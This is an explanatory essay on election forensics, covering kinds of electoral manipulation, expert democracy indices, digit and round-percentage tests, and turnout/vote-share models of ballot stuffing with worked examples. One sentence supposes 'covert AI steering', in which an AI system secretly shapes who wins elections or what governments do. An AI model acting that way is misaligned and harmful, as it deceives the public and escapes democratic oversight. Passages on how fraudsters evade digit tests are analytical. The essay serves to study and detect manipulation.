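# Election forensics and democracy indices: how manipulated elections are detected, and whether covert AI steering would show

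## Kinds of election manipulation and the traces they leave

Birch's *Electoral Corruption* (2011), a survey of research on the subject, defines election manipulation as the abuse of electoral institutions for personal or political gain. This covers acts as different as banning a rival party, buying votes and recording a result without counting the votes. Hicken and Mebane's *A Guide to Election Forensics* (2017) cites data on national elections in more than 170 countries between 1978 and 2004, in which 61% of the countries had some known cheating and 27% had major problems.

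People who manipulate elections usually try to hide it, so researchers work from indirect evidence. Some use election forensics, which statistically searches official vote counts for patterns that honest voting and counting would be unlikely to produce. Others build expert-coded indices, which turn specialists' answers to fixed questions about a country or an election into a score. Whether either method can detect a given manipulation depends largely on where in the electoral process it happens, which is easiest to see by following a single vote.

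### From a voter's choice to a published result

A government can manipulate an election while voters are still forming their preferences, by restricting who runs and what voters hear about the candidates. *Elections Without Democracy* (Schedler 2002), an essay on how authoritarian rulers control elections, describes ways of keeping rivals off the ballot that range from murder to the much more common banning of parties and disqualifying of candidates. Presidents in Côte d'Ivoire, Kenya and Zambia stopped their most serious competitors from running with nationality clauses written to exclude them. A government can also let its rivals run but limit what voters hear about them, by filling state broadcasts with its own message and harassing private media into ignoring the opposition. Transparency International's *Introduction to electoral corruption* classes the manipulation of state media as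 an abuse of state resources, separate from "rigging", such as ballot stuffing and the mis-recording of votes. The distinction is useful here because a government can manipulate state media while every ballot is real and every count correct.

Voters have to be on the register to vote. Officials can delete names, add false ones, or set identification rules that formally apply to everyone but exclude particular groups in practice. The false names can later be used to account for false ballots.

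At the polling station, officials check the voter's identity, and the voter signs the list, marks a ballot in private and puts it in the box. Coercion and vote buying take effect when the voter marks the ballot. The voter and the ballot are genuine, but the vote reflects a threat or a payment. Some settings make pressure easier. The *Election Observation Handbook*, a manual for election observers sent by the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE), warns that soldiers voting in barracks may have to do so in front of their officers.

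Ballot stuffing means adding ballots that no voter cast. It can happen during voting or after officials have opened the box for the count. Mobile boxes, which officials carry to ill and elderly voters, are a particular worry because they lack some of the usual polling-station controls.

In most countries, counting begins at the polling station when voting ends. Hand counting is still the most common method worldwide, according to the ACE Project's *Results Management Systems*, part of an online reference on running elections. Officials typically seal the slot of the ballot box, account for the unused ballots, open the box, check that the number of ballots matches the number of signatures on the voter list, and then sort and count the ballots. They enter the totals on the station's official form, called a results protocol. More ballots than signatures suggests ballot stuffing or sloppy record-keeping.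 Anyone in the room can see the mismatch, so people who stuff boxes sometimes forge signatures too. Officials can also falsify the result at this stage by writing down invented figures without counting (a fabricated count), or by counting properly and then crediting one candidate's ballots to another (vote switching).

The protocol then goes to a higher commission, which adds up the results from the stations in its area and sends a regional total to the national commission. Somebody can alter the totals at this stage by swapping one protocol for another on the way or by entering different numbers at the tabulation centre. The warning signs that the OSCE lists for its observers include protocols written in pencil and results that pass through local government offices before they reach the commission. In its experience, fraud is more likely during counting and tabulation than during voting.

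The main defence at this stage is openness. The Carter Center, an American organisation that observes elections, drew its *Summary of Election Obligations and Standards for Electoral Transparency* (2026) from international law and practice. The summary asks officials to post results at the counting station, send tallies upward in the open, give copies of the protocols to party agents and observers, and keep the ballots for later review. If the authorities also publish each station's result online, a party can compare its own copies with the official figures, and analysts can use the results for election forensics. Sometimes there is a good reason to withhold station results. Where a village might face reprisals for how it voted, the ACE Project suggests that officials consider mixing ballots from different areas before they count. This protects the voters but also destroys the local record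 that a forensic analyst would need.

Even after an honest count, the winners may have no real power. Schedler calls one form of manipulation "tutelage", in which elected officials hold their powers on paper while somebody unaccountable, historically the military, makes the decisions. In covert AI steering, an AI system shapes who wins elections or what governments do without the public knowing, while elections and offices continue. This could happen at this stage or any earlier one.

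### What the figures for one precinct can show

A precinct, or polling station, is the smallest unit for which officials count and report votes. Turnout is the number of ballots cast divided by the number of registered voters or, in some sources, eligible voters. Vote share is a candidate's votes divided by all valid votes, which exclude spoiled ballots.

Suppose a precinct has 1,000 registered voters, of whom 600 cast a ballot. Twelve ballots are invalid, and candidate A gets 294 of the remaining 588. Turnout is 60% and A's share is 50%. If a corrupt official stuffs the box with 100 ballots for A, turnout rises to 70% and A's share to 57%. If the official instead switches 100 votes from an opponent to A, turnout stays at 60% and A's share rises to 67%. Switching is more efficient because each switched ballot adds a vote for A and removes one from an opponent. Vote buying could produce either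 set of figures, depending on whether the money brings out people who would have stayed at home or changes the votes of people who would have voted anyway. If state television persuaded the voters, the figures would reflect the choices they then made.

### Hybrid regimes

Political scientists use the term "hybrid regimes" for governments that hold multiparty elections under conditions that fall short of democracy. Schedler describes a "foggy zone" between liberal democracy and outright dictatorship and divides it in two: electoral democracies, which get elections right but are weak on things like the rule of law, and electoral authoritarian regimes, whose elections break minimal democratic norms. By his count, 58 of the 151 countries outside the established Western democracies were electoral authoritarian in 2001. *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026), the annual report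 of the Varieties of Democracy project (V-Dem) at the University of Gothenburg, classifies 57 countries with 46% of the world's people as "electoral autocracies", its label for such regimes, at the end of 2025. These regimes have constitutional courts, legislatures and regular elections, and in form, as Schedler wrote in *Authoritarianism's Last Line of Defense* (2010), they are almost indistinguishable from liberal democracies.

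### Two families of tools

Election forensics analyses published vote counts. Hicken and Mebane, who develop forensic methods, see coverage as its main strength. An analyst can examine every precinct in a country, including those that observers could not reach, and can state how uncertain the findings are. This requires detailed data. Ideally, the authorities publish turnout, valid and invalid ballots and every candidate's votes for each polling station. If they publish only a national summary, there is little to analyse.

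Expert indices draw on what specialists know about the entire process, including the courts, the broadcasters and the treatment of opposition parties. V-Dem collects judgements from over 4,200 scholars and other experts on more than 600 attributes of democracy, according to Nord and colleagues. The separate Electoral Integrity Project surveys experts about individual elections. Such detail is fairly new. In 2002 Schedler complained that no democracy index recorded which part of the electoral process a regime had broken. The indices' weakness is that they rest on judgement, and specialists can only report what they have noticed.

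The table matches the manipulations above to these tools. Some of the best evidence comes from people who kept a copy of a protocol or can reopen a ballot box, so it belongs to neither family of tools.

| Manipulation | Where it enters | Trace in the published results | Tool that could detect it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exclusion of candidates | Before voting | None in the counts, though the exclusion is often public | Expert index |
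| Media control | Before voting | None that separates it from ordinary persuasion | Expert index |
| Coercion, vote buying | Polling station | Sometimes unusual turnout or support in the affected precincts | Expert index; forensics in some cases |
| Ballot stuffing | Ballot box | Turnout and the favoured side's share rise together | Forensics; expert index if witnesses report it |
| Fabricated count | Precinct count | Digits or round figures that honest counting would rarely produce | Forensics |
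| Vote switching | Precinct count | Share rises, turnout does not | Forensics, with difficulty; recount of the ballots |
| Altered totals | Tabulation | Official figures differ from copies of the protocols | Comparison of protocols; forensics if the altered figures are precinct-level |
| Control of elected officials | After the election | None | Expert index, if specialists know of it |

Governments can switch between the kinds of manipulation in the table. According to Schedler, Mexico's long-ruling Institutional Revolutionary Party responded to growing competition in the early 1980s with electoral fraud. When reforms made fraud harder, it relied on state money and friendly media, and once the media had opened up, local bosses fell back on intimidation and vote buying, mostly without effect. Schedler did not know whether this sequence was typical, but there is some wider support for the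 idea. *Introduction to the Virtual Issue*, Levin and Alvarez's overview of forensic research in the journal *Political Analysis*, cites work by Simpser and Donno (2012) which found that election monitoring can lead incumbents to replace traditional fraud with other kinds of manipulation. If this holds generally, better scrutiny of the count will push some manipulation into the upper rows of the table, where forensics has the least to work with.

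### Anomaly and fraud

An anomaly is a departure from the pattern that analysts expect of honest results, and fraud is only one possible cause. The International Foundation for Electoral Systems, in a definition that Levin and Alvarez quote, describes fraud as "deliberate wrong-doing by election officials or other electoral stakeholders" that distorts the will of the voters. Vote counts can reveal an anomaly, but they cannot establish that anyone acted deliberately or did wrong.

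Honest elections produce anomalies for ordinary reasons. Some voters vote strategically, leaving a favourite who cannot win for a candidate who can. Parties work harder to turn out their supporters in some districts than in others. Officials also make mistakes. Birch thinks that many problems in contemporary elections come from inexperience and weak administration, and that it is often impossible in practice to tell error from intent.

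Hicken and Mebane say the field's core challenge is to tell the effects of fraud from those of normal politics, and they acknowledge that extra information does not always settle it. For example, an anomaly may disappear once the analyst accounts for which precincts lie in the ruling party's home region. The same counts could come from loyal voters there, without any fraud, or from loyal officials there who committed fraud.

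In *The Logic of Electoral Authoritarianism*, Schedler argues that an official result combines what the voters wanted with what the authorities did to the vote. Neither can be observed directly, so the result alone can't show how much each contributed. He says researchers can either treat a weak opposition as a stand-in for manipulation or learn enough about the case to judge it as a whole. The first method is risky because an opposition may be weak simply because the government is popular. Expert indices are more or less an attempt to apply the second, slower method to every country at once.

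A false positive is an honest election or precinct that a test flags as suspicious, and a false negative is a manipulated one that the test misses. When fraud is rare, even a decent test gives mostly false alarms. Imagine 10,000 precincts, 200 of them fraudulent, and a test that catches 80% of the fraudulent ones and wrongly flags 5% of the honest ones. It will flag 160 fraudulent precincts and 490 honest ones, so about three flags in four are wrong. These errors can have serious consequences. The turmoil after Kenya's disputed 2007 presidential election led to more than 1,000 deaths, and a false accusation of fraud can feed a dispute just as a true one can.

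The absence of an anomaly also does not show that an election was honest. Hicken and Mebane warn that the telltale patterns arise only from particular kinds of fraud, so their absence is not evidence that there was none. Taken literally, this is slightly too strong, because if a test reliably catches large-scale ballot stuffing and finds nothing, large-scale ballot stuffing has become less likely. But the test has no bearing on whether the government bought votes, controlled the news or kept its strongest opponent off the ballot.

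## Digit tests and round percentages: finding invented numbers

An official who fabricates a count has to invent numbers, which people do badly. In an honest count, the digits that don't affect who wins are close to random. People imitating randomness favour some digits and avoid repeating digits, and if they don't expect anyone to check, they may settle for round numbers. Digit tests check reported vote counts for these patterns, and a related method checks for too many round percentages.

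Beber and Scacco (2012), in *What the Numbers Say*, review the psychology experiments behind this idea. In one, 458 students each wrote 25 random digits. Seventy percent never wrote the same digit twice in a row, which a random number generator would do only 8% of the time. In another, 20 students each wrote 2,500 digits. They preferred 1, 2 and 3 to zero and most of the larger digits, and they wrote neighbouring pairs such as 12 and 23 too often. Paying people to be random did not remove the biases, and people who had taken a statistics course did no better than others.

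Some evidence also comes from real fraud. The US Office of Research Integrity, which investigates misconduct in health research, published three cases in which it accused scientists of fabricating data and the scientists admitted wrongdoing. In each case, the last digits of the suspect numbers were unevenly distributed, while those of comparable genuine data were not.

### Second digits and Benford's law

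In many collections of numbers, such as company sales and city populations, low first digits are more common than high ones. This pattern is called Benford's law. Deckert, Myagkov and Ordeshook (2011), in *Benford's Law and the Detection of Election Fraud*, illustrate it with an investment of $100 that doubles every year. The balance spends twelve months in the $100s, about seven in the $200s and less than two in the $900s, so someone who checks it at a random moment will probably see a low first digit.

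First digits are not much use for detecting election fraud, because precinct sizes largely determine them. Deckert and colleagues cite an example from the political scientist Henry Brady. If two candidates are in a close race in districts of 100 to 1,000 voters, their counts will most often begin with 4, 5 or 6, even if the election is honest.

In 2006 Walter Mebane, co-author of *A Guide to Election Forensics*, proposed looking at the second digit instead. His abstract, which the blog post *Benford's Law and election outcomes* (2006) reproduces, describes the method as apparently useful for precinct counts but not for counts from individual voting machines. Under Benford's law, the probability that the second digit is d is

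P(d) = Σ log₁₀(1 + 1/(10k + d)), summed over k = 1, 2, …, 9

Here k is the first digit. For d = 0, the formula adds up the probabilities that a number begins with 10, 20, 30 and so on up to 90. The expected frequencies fall slowly from 0 to 9:

| Second digit | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected frequency (%) | 12.0 | 11.4 | 10.9 | 10.4 | 10.0 | 9.7 | 9.3 | 9.0 | 8.8 | 8.5 |

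To compare real counts with this pattern, an analyst calculates a chi-square statistic. If O is the number of counts that have a given second digit and E is the number that Benford's law predicts, then

χ² = Σ (O − E)² / E, summed over the ten digits

If the counts follow the law, the statistic averages 9 and exceeds 16.92 only 5% of the time. *The Fingerprints of Fraud* (Mack, 2016) uses 16.92 as the threshold for a significant deviation. A simpler version of the test compares the average second digit with 4.187, the average the law predicts.

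The weak point of these tests is the assumption that honest vote counts follow Benford's law. Mebane originally argued that a vote count results from a series of uncertain events, such as whether people vote, whom they choose and what mistakes they make. Mixtures of unrelated random processes do tend towards Benford's law. But Deckert and colleagues point out that when many local officials commit fraud, each using their own method, they add another random process, which could bring the counts closer to the law.

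They tested the idea on simulated elections with 1,000 districts and two candidates, in which people voted for the candidate closer to their views. To create fraudulent versions, they moved up to 30% of the loser's votes in each district (15% on average) to the winner. They then checked whether each candidate's average second digit differed significantly from 4.187. When all districts had the same number of voters, 80 of the 102 averages from honest elections failed the test, compared with 72 of 102 from fraudulent ones. The test did better when district sizes varied, as they do in real elections, but it still flagged 34% of the honest averages and missed 60% of the fraudulent ones.

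The second-digit test gave misleading results in Ukraine. The Supreme Court annulled the presidential runoff of November 2004 after an official testified that about 1.1 million votes for Viktor Yanukovich had appeared from nowhere in the election commission's figures. Ukrainians voted again in December under much closer observation. The average second digit of the turnout figures was 4.22 in November and 4.39 in December. The December average was further from the expected 4.187, so the test pointed to the wrong election. In the 2007 parliamentary election, officials in the Donetsk region moved at least 100,000 votes from Yanukovich's party to the allied Socialists, who were struggling to reach the 3% threshold for seats. These votes were as much as 80% of the Socialists' total there. Even so, the Socialists' average second digit (4.08) was closer to 4.187 than that of Yanukovich's party (3.66),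 which had lost only a small part of its vote.

Mebane replied in *Comment on "Benford's Law and the Detection of Election Fraud"* (2011) and conceded the critics' main point, that a second-digit average different from 4.187 is not evidence of fraud. Presidential votes in Los Angeles deviated strongly in both 2000 and 2004, and no reasonable person thinks massive fraud went unnoticed there. But he objected to how the critics had reached their conclusion. Their simulation used normal distributions, whose second digits generally do not follow Benford's law, so the test was bound to fail. They also simulated districts of up to 20,000 voters and used county totals for Ukraine in 2004, although Mebane had worked with precincts.

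These objections are fair, but they do not refute the Donetsk result, which comes from precinct data. As a remedy, Mebane proposes working out which second digits a normal election would produce, given the political situation and how voters act strategically, and looking for departures from that. This may be possible, but it gives up the test's main attraction, which was that an analyst needed only the vote counts.

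Mack's dissertation examined which kinds of fraud the test would catch. Mack took the real results from 15 districts that Conservative candidates had narrowly lost in Canada's 2008 election and added simulated fraudulent votes for those candidates. The test did best when the fraud was both extreme and very regular. It caught about 70% of cases in which fraud affected about three-quarters of polling stations, added the same number of votes at each, and made the Conservatives win by 35%. When local fraudsters acted independently, it caught at most 20% of cases.

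### Benford's law and the 2020 US election

After the 2020 US presidential election, supporters of Donald Trump shared charts showing that Joe Biden's precinct counts in cities such as Chicago did not follow Benford's law. Many of these charts used first digits, and Brady's example explains their results. Chicago's precincts are fairly similar in size and Biden won most of them easily, so his counts bunched in the hundreds. Trump's counts were smaller and spread over a wider range in relative terms, so they fit Benford's law better.

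Mebane responded within weeks with a paper on "inappropriate applications" of Benford's law. He found that the data contained "essentially no evidence that election frauds occurred".

*No Evidence for Systematic Voter Fraud* (Eggers, Garro and Grimmer, 2021) reviewed the most prominent statistical claims about the election. The claims' basic logic was that some feature of the results would be very unlikely in a fair election, so the election was not fair. The paper found that every supposed anomaly was either not a fact or not anomalous. For example, an expert declaration in a lawsuit by Texas put the odds against Biden's performance in four states at more than a quadrillion to one. The calculation tested whether Biden had the same level of support as Hillary Clinton in 2016. Rejecting that hypothesis shows only that Biden was more popular than Clinton, which is not evidence of fraud. The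 Benford charts had the same flaw, since they tested whether the counts fit Benford's law, and counts from fair elections often don't.

### Last digits

Beber and Scacco use the last digit, where there is a much better reason to expect a particular pattern. Suppose a party wins anywhere between 100 and 600 votes at each polling station. Any ten consecutive numbers, such as 240 to 249, include every last digit exactly once. If a station is about as likely to report 241 votes as 248, all ten last digits are about equally likely. The probability will rise or fall slightly within each group of ten, but the rises in one part of the range offset the falls in another. Beber and Scacco prove that last digits are about equally likely for a wide class of distributions, so the analyst does not need to know which one applies to a given country.

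The argument fails if the counts vary very little, with a standard deviation below about 10, or if many have only one or two digits. The test is therefore unsuitable for minor candidates and very small polling stations.

In 1,000 counts from an honest election, each last digit should appear about 100 times, and chance will usually keep it between about 81 and 119. If officials invented 200 of the counts, ended 30% of these in zero and spread the rest evenly over the other nine digits, there would be about 140 zeros, 80 from the honest counts and 60 from the invented ones. Every other digit would appear about 96 times. The extra zeros would add 40²/100 = 16 to the chi-square statistic, and the shortfall in the other digits would add about 1.8. Chance variation adds another 9 on average, so the expected total is about 27, well above the threshold of 16.92. If the officials had invented only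 50 counts in the same way, there would be about 110 zeros and the expected total would be about 10, which is practically indistinguishable from the 9 expected in an honest election.

Beber and Scacco applied the test to result sheets from Nigeria's 2003 presidential election, in which observers had reported extensive fraud. They examined four columns on the handwritten sheets for all 204 wards of Plateau state: the votes for each of the two main parties, the number of registered voters and the total vote. All four contained too many numbers ending in zero. A clean election would produce digits this uneven about 1% of the time for the ruling party's votes, and less than 0.01% of the time for each of the other columns. They found no such pattern in Sweden's 2002 parliamentary election, which they used as an example of a clean election.

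An innocent explanation for the suspicious digits is that tired officials rounded their figures. Beber and Scacco argue that if officials had rounded the totals, the party votes would often not add up to them. But the wards with suspicious digits were generally not the ones with many addition errors. Beber and Scacco suspect that officials chose a round total first and then invented party votes to match it.

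This is plausible, but the Nigerian pattern does not quite match the psychology experiments. People in the experiments tended to avoid zero as a last digit, and the sheets did not show the expected shortage of repeated digits. The result also depends heavily on the zeros, since the remaining last digits were not significantly uneven when Beber and Scacco left out the numbers ending in zero.

Observers generally considered Senegal's 2000 presidential election clean and its 2007 election doubtful. Beber and Scacco compared the two and found that last digits were evenly distributed in 2000, but that zero appeared too often in 2007.

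Medzihorsky (2015), in *Election Fraud*, reanalysed these data and questioned the use of significance tests altogether. At the usual 5% threshold, one clean election in 20 will fail, so anyone who checks enough elections will wrongly flag some. With enough counts, even a trivial unevenness becomes statistically significant. Medzihorsky prefers to measure the size of the departure from an even distribution, and offers two indices. Δ is the smallest share of last digits one would have to change to make the distribution perfectly even, and π* is the smallest share one would have to remove.

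In the example where officials invented 200 of the counts, or 20%, Δ is 4% and π* is 4.4% if we ignore chance variation, so neither index measures the true amount of fraud. Chance also affects both indices. In an honest set of 1,000 counts, random variation alone would produce a Δ of nearly 4%, so small values mean little unless the data set is large.

Senegal's 2000 and 2007 elections look much more alike on the indices. The Δ for the winner, Abdoulaye Wade, was 2% in 2000 and 3% in 2007. Only the 2007 figure was statistically significant, but that year also had nearly twice as many counts. The runner-up's last digits were significantly uneven in both elections. Beber and Scacco missed this for 2000 because they pooled the runner-up's votes with the numbers of registered voters. The 2000 election may have been dirtier than observers thought. The other possibility, which Medzihorsky calls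 simpler and more troubling, is that honest and fraudulent elections in Senegal produce practically the same last digits, so the test can't tell them apart.

The last-digit test also relies on fraudsters inventing entire vote counts. In *Election fraud, digit tests and how humans fabricate vote counts*, Mack and Stoetzer (2019) had participants falsify election returns in a laboratory. The participants changed as few polling stations as they needed to reach their target. When the task called for extremely heavy fraud, they changed the leading digits. Changing 212 to 512, for example, adds 300 votes without altering the last digit. The test signalled fraud only if participants had altered a substantial share of the last digits, which fits the arithmetic above. Nobody knows how closely laboratory participants resemble real election officials, but the strategies they found are simple.

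### Whole-number percentages

Officials may care more about percentages than counts, since their superiors are likely to judge them by turnout and the ruling party's share. Kobak, Shpilkin and Pshenichnikov (2014), in *Integer Percentages as Electoral Falsification Fingerprints*, looked for traces of this preference in the Russian presidential elections of 2000, 2004, 2008 and 2012 and the parliamentary elections of 2003, 2007 and 2011.

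Russian polling-station protocols contain numbers of voters and ballots but no percentages, so innocent rounding is an unlikely explanation for round percentages. An official who wants 70% turnout at a station with 974 registered voters has to report 682 voters, which is not a round number.

Kobak and colleagues counted the stations where either turnout or the winner's share of the ballots cast was within 0.05 percentage points of a whole number. Each percentage has roughly a one-in-ten chance of this, so about 19% of stations should qualify by chance. The exact figure depends on the sizes of the stations. At a station with exactly 100 voters, for example, every possible turnout is a whole percentage. The researchers excluded stations with fewer than 100 registered voters and those reporting turnout or a winner's share above 99%. They then used a Monte Carlo simulation (repeated random draws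 by computer) to estimate how many of the remaining stations should qualify by chance.

The simulation uses each station's reported percentages as probabilities. If a station with 1,000 registered voters reported 60% turnout, each of 1,000 simulated voters gets a 60% chance of voting, and the simulated turnout typically lands a point or two away from 60%. The simulation does the same for the winner's share and repeats the process for every station in the country. The simulated election resembles the real one in most respects, but the process removes any preference for whole-number percentages. Kobak and colleagues ran 10,000 of these simulations for each year.

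In 2000 and 2003, the actual number of stations with whole-number percentages was within the normal range of the simulations. From 2004 onward it was higher than in any of the 10,000 simulations. The excess was typically around 1,000 stations and reached almost 2,000 in 2008, out of roughly 95,000. It appeared mainly at percentages above 70 and was largest at multiples of five, such as 75%, 80% and 85%. Results just above a whole number were more common than results just below one, as you would expect if officials were trying to reach a target.

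When Kobak and colleagues checked this finding, they found no excess at half percentages such as 75.5%, and none at whole percentages in recent elections in Germany, Poland and Spain. Leaving out stations with round counts reduced the Russian excess only slightly. Fifteen of Russia's 83 regions, including the city of Moscow, accounted for nearly all of it. Mebane's 2011 comment cites work with Kirill Kalinin suggesting that regional governors use round figures to signal loyalty to the central government, and that the figures are related to how much money the centre sends their regions.

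Kobak and colleagues call their indicator "irrefutable", which is a strong word for any statistical result, but it is hard to think of an honest process that would produce whole percentages only after 2003, mostly above 70% and mostly in 15 regions. The evidence for this indicator is better than for either of the digit tests. We can't use it to work out how many votes were false, though, because a dishonest station may not report a whole percentage, and some of its ballots may be genuine.

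### Why honest elections also have spikes

The simulated baseline is needed because some round vote shares are common even in clean elections. *Detecting Election Fraud from Irregularities in Vote-Share Distributions* (Rozenas 2017) explains why. In a precinct with 1,000 voters, a party can win exactly half of the vote in 500 ways (one vote out of two, two out of four, and so on up to 500 out of 1,000), but exactly 63.9% in only one way, with 639 votes out of 1,000. In general, a precinct with n voters can produce a fraction whose denominator in lowest terms is m at about n/m different levels of turnout.

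Rozenas calculates the odds for a precinct of 1,000 voters in which each person has a 50% chance of voting, and each person who votes has a 59% chance of supporting the ruling party. The party will get exactly 60% about 0.7% of the time, but exactly 59%, its true level of support, only about 0.09% of the time. This is because 60% is three-fifths, which is possible whenever the number of votes cast is a multiple of five, while 59% requires a multiple of 100.

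A detailed enough graph of vote shares will therefore spike at one-half, three-fifths, two-thirds and three-quarters in almost any country with precincts of this size. After Russia's 2011 parliamentary election, protesters carried posters showing such spikes as evidence of fraud. The largest spike in the election results, at exactly 50% for the ruling United Russia party, was no larger than honest voting could have produced.

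Rozenas's resampled kernel density method separates the suspicious spikes from the harmless ones. It has four steps:

1. Estimate how the underlying rates of turnout and support vary from precinct to precinct. The method assumes that they vary smoothly, so that there is no cluster of precincts whose underlying support is exactly 75%.
2. Draw a turnout rate and a support rate for each precinct from these smooth distributions, and simulate the voting. Repeat this about 1,000 times.
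3. Plot a very fine-grained curve of the vote shares (a kernel density) for the real election and for each simulated one.
4. Find the points at which the real curve is higher than every simulated curve. Count how many more precincts there are around those points than in the average simulation, and express the total as a share of all precincts.

The simulated elections include the spikes at simple fractions that occur without fraud, so only the excess counts as suspicious. For Russia's 2011 election, the estimated excess was between 0.86% and 1.01% of precincts, mostly at high shares such as 75% and 85%. The estimate was 0.24% for Russia's 2003 election, which observers considered relatively clean, and 0.07% for Canada's 2011 election, with a margin of uncertainty that nearly reached zero. When Rozenas planted known amounts of fraud in artificial data, the method recovered them fairly accurately,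 but the data came from the same model of voting that the method assumes.

This does not undermine the findings of Kobak and colleagues, because their simulations also divide whole numbers of votes by whole numbers of voters and so produce the same spikes that occur without fraud. But people who judge a graph by eye could mistake those spikes for evidence of fraud.

Rozenas also ran both digit tests on the same elections. The second-digit test flagged all of them, including Canada's and an artificial election with no fraud. The last-digit test flagged all four Russian elections and did not flag the Canadian one, but it missed the artificial elections in which Rozenas had falsified only the vote shares. An analyst who relies on a single test is therefore assuming that officials cheated in a particular way. Rozenas recommends using several tests together, for instance through machine learning.

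### Stuffed ballots and random number generators

Officials who know about digit tests can evade them. Beber and Scacco's method works only if people invent the numbers without help, and Medzihorsky points out that dice or a random number generator would defeat it. Beber and Scacco reply that having to switch methods makes fraud harder, even if it does not stop it. That argument was probably stronger when officials had to fill in false returns by hand, because a simple computer program can now produce thousands of results with ordinary digits.

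Ballot stuffing can evade digit tests without such precautions. In the precinct from the previous section, candidate A had 294 genuine votes and a corrupt official added 100 ballots. If the staff then count the box honestly, they will report 394 votes for A, and nobody will have invented a number. The same is true if the official adds 73 ballots, or a different number at every station. The last digits of the genuine vote counts were already evenly spread, and they stay evenly spread after the addition. Whole percentages would reveal the fraud only if officials kept adding ballots until they reached a round target.

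This gap seems to matter in practice. In Nigeria's Plateau state, about one ward in seven reported turnout above 95%, which is hard to believe, but these were generally not the wards with suspicious digits. Beber and Scacco think the unreliable voter register explains part of the mismatch, and that extreme turnout and suspicious digits probably reflect different kinds of fraud. To find stuffed ballots, an analyst has to look at how turnout and vote share move together.

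## Turnout and vote-share patterns left by ballot stuffing

An election fingerprint is a plot of precincts with turnout on one axis and the winner's vote share on the other. In an honest election, the precincts usually form a single rounded cloud. Most are fairly close to the national average, and a precinct's turnout is a weak predictor of its vote share.

Ballot stuffing changes a precinct's position on the plot. Suppose a precinct has 1,000 registered voters, and 400 of them cast valid ballots, 140 for the ruling party. The table shows what happens as officials add ballots for that party.

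| Ballots added | Turnout | Ruling party's share |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 35.0% |
| 100 | 50% | 48.0% |
| 200 | 60% | 56.7% |
| 400 | 80% | 67.5% |
| 600 | 100% | 74.0% |

The ruling party's share rises quickly at first and then more slowly. The 260 genuine opposition votes stay in the box, so the share can't exceed 74% even if officials add a ballot for every absent voter. Stuffing alone therefore can't explain a precinct that reports 100% turnout and 100% for the ruling party. Unless its voters were unanimous, someone threw out, switched or didn't count the opposition's ballots.

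When officials stuff some boxes heavily, some lightly and some not at all, the affected precincts form a tail that stretches from the cloud of unaffected precincts towards high turnout and high support. Russian analysts call it a comet tail. If officials stuffed every box to the same degree, the whole cloud would move and no precinct would stand out. Vote switching doesn't produce a tail like this because it leaves turnout unchanged.

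### The Klimek model

Peter Klimek's team at the Medical University of Vienna developed a statistical test based on the fingerprint. Their preprint, *It's not the voting that's democracy, it's the counting* (Klimek, Yegorov and colleagues, 2012), plotted turnout against vote share for 12 elections in 11 countries. In Russia and Uganda, the points spread towards high turnout and high support, with a second cluster near 100% on both axes. In the 2011 Russian data, that cluster included roughly 3,000 units, with more than two million registered people, where every vote went to United Russia.

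The team first tried to capture the difference with one number per precinct, the logarithmic vote rate:

ν = log((N − W) / W)

N is the number of registered voters and W the number of votes for the winner, so ν compares registered voters who did not vote for the winner, including those who stayed at home, with those who did. With natural logarithms, ν is 0 if half of all registered voters backed the winner, 1.1 if a quarter did, and −4.6 if 99% did. Earlier research had found that these values roughly follow a normal distribution in honest elections. Precincts with near-total support for the winner stretch one end of the distribution, which raises its kurtosis, a measure of how much extreme values contribute to the spread. The formula doesn't work if every registered voter backed the winner. The team therefore had to leave out 324 Russian units from 2012 that reported 100% turnout and 100%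 support, which made Russia's results look closer to a normal distribution than they were.

Kurtosis depends on how finely the authorities divide the results, so it is a poor basis for comparing countries. In their preprint's abstract, Klimek, Yegorov and colleagues reported that the kurtosis of suspicious elections was a hundred times the normal level for some levels of detail, but the text gave a figure of two to three times for the coarsest level. They were more cautious in the journal version, *Statistical detection of systematic election irregularities* (2012), where they wrote only that it "substantially" exceeded the normal level. They also dropped a claim from the abstract that elections with certain statistical properties "do not represent the will of the people".

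The main contribution of both versions is a model that simulates an honest election, adds fraud, and looks for the amount of fraud that best reproduces the official results. In the preprint it works as follows:

1. Find the most common turnout and the most common share for the winner. Fraud inflates averages, so the model uses the first peak of each distribution as the centre of the honest cloud.
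2. Measure the honest spread from precincts below the peak, which stuffing should affect least. The spread of vote shares above the peak sets how intense the simulated fraud can be.
3. Give each precinct its real number of registered voters, and draw its turnout and its support for the winner independently from normal distributions with these centres and spreads. This is the simulated honest election.
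4. Apply incremental fraud to a randomly chosen fraction of precincts, f_i, and extreme fraud to another fraction, f_e.
5. Compare the simulated distribution of vote shares with the real one. Try every value of f_i and f_e from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01, and keep the pair that fits best. Repeat the search 100 times and average the results.

In a precinct with incremental fraud, the winner receives

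N × [av + x(1 − a) + x^α(1 − v)a]

Here a is the honest turnout, v is the winner's honest share, and x is the intensity of the fraud, between 0 and 1. The three terms are the winner's genuine votes, false votes in the names of people who stayed at home, and votes taken from opponents. The exponent α sets the balance between stuffing ballots and taking votes. Suppose 1,000 people are registered, turnout is 60%, the winner's honest share is 50% and x is 0.25. The winner has 300 genuine votes and gains 100 stuffed ballots. If α is 2, the winner also takes about 19 votes from opponents and has 60% of the reported vote. If α is 0.5, the winner takes 150 and has 79%. Extreme fraud uses the same formula with x close to 1, so the winner gets the vote of nearly every registered voter.

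The preprint gives these estimates:

| Election | Incremental fraud (f_i) | Extreme fraud (f_e) | α |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia 2003, parliament | 31% of units | 0.9% | 2.5 |
| Russia 2007, parliament | 64% | 3.8% | 2.2 |
| Russia 2011, parliament | 64% | 3.3% | 2.3 |
| Russia 2012, president | 39% | 2.1% | 1.5 |
| Uganda, president | 49% | 1.1% | 0.31 |
| Switzerland, parliament | 0% | 0% | – |

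The percentages are shares of units, not votes, so an f_i of 64% means that about two-thirds of Russian units in 2011 had results that looked inflated, some of them only slightly. The values of α suggest that stuffing dominated in Russia and miscounting in Uganda. For the other eight countries, the model found no fraud or almost none, a much better record than the second-digit test, which flagged even Canada. The estimates also changed little when the team merged Russian precincts into larger units, even when only about 85 regions remained.

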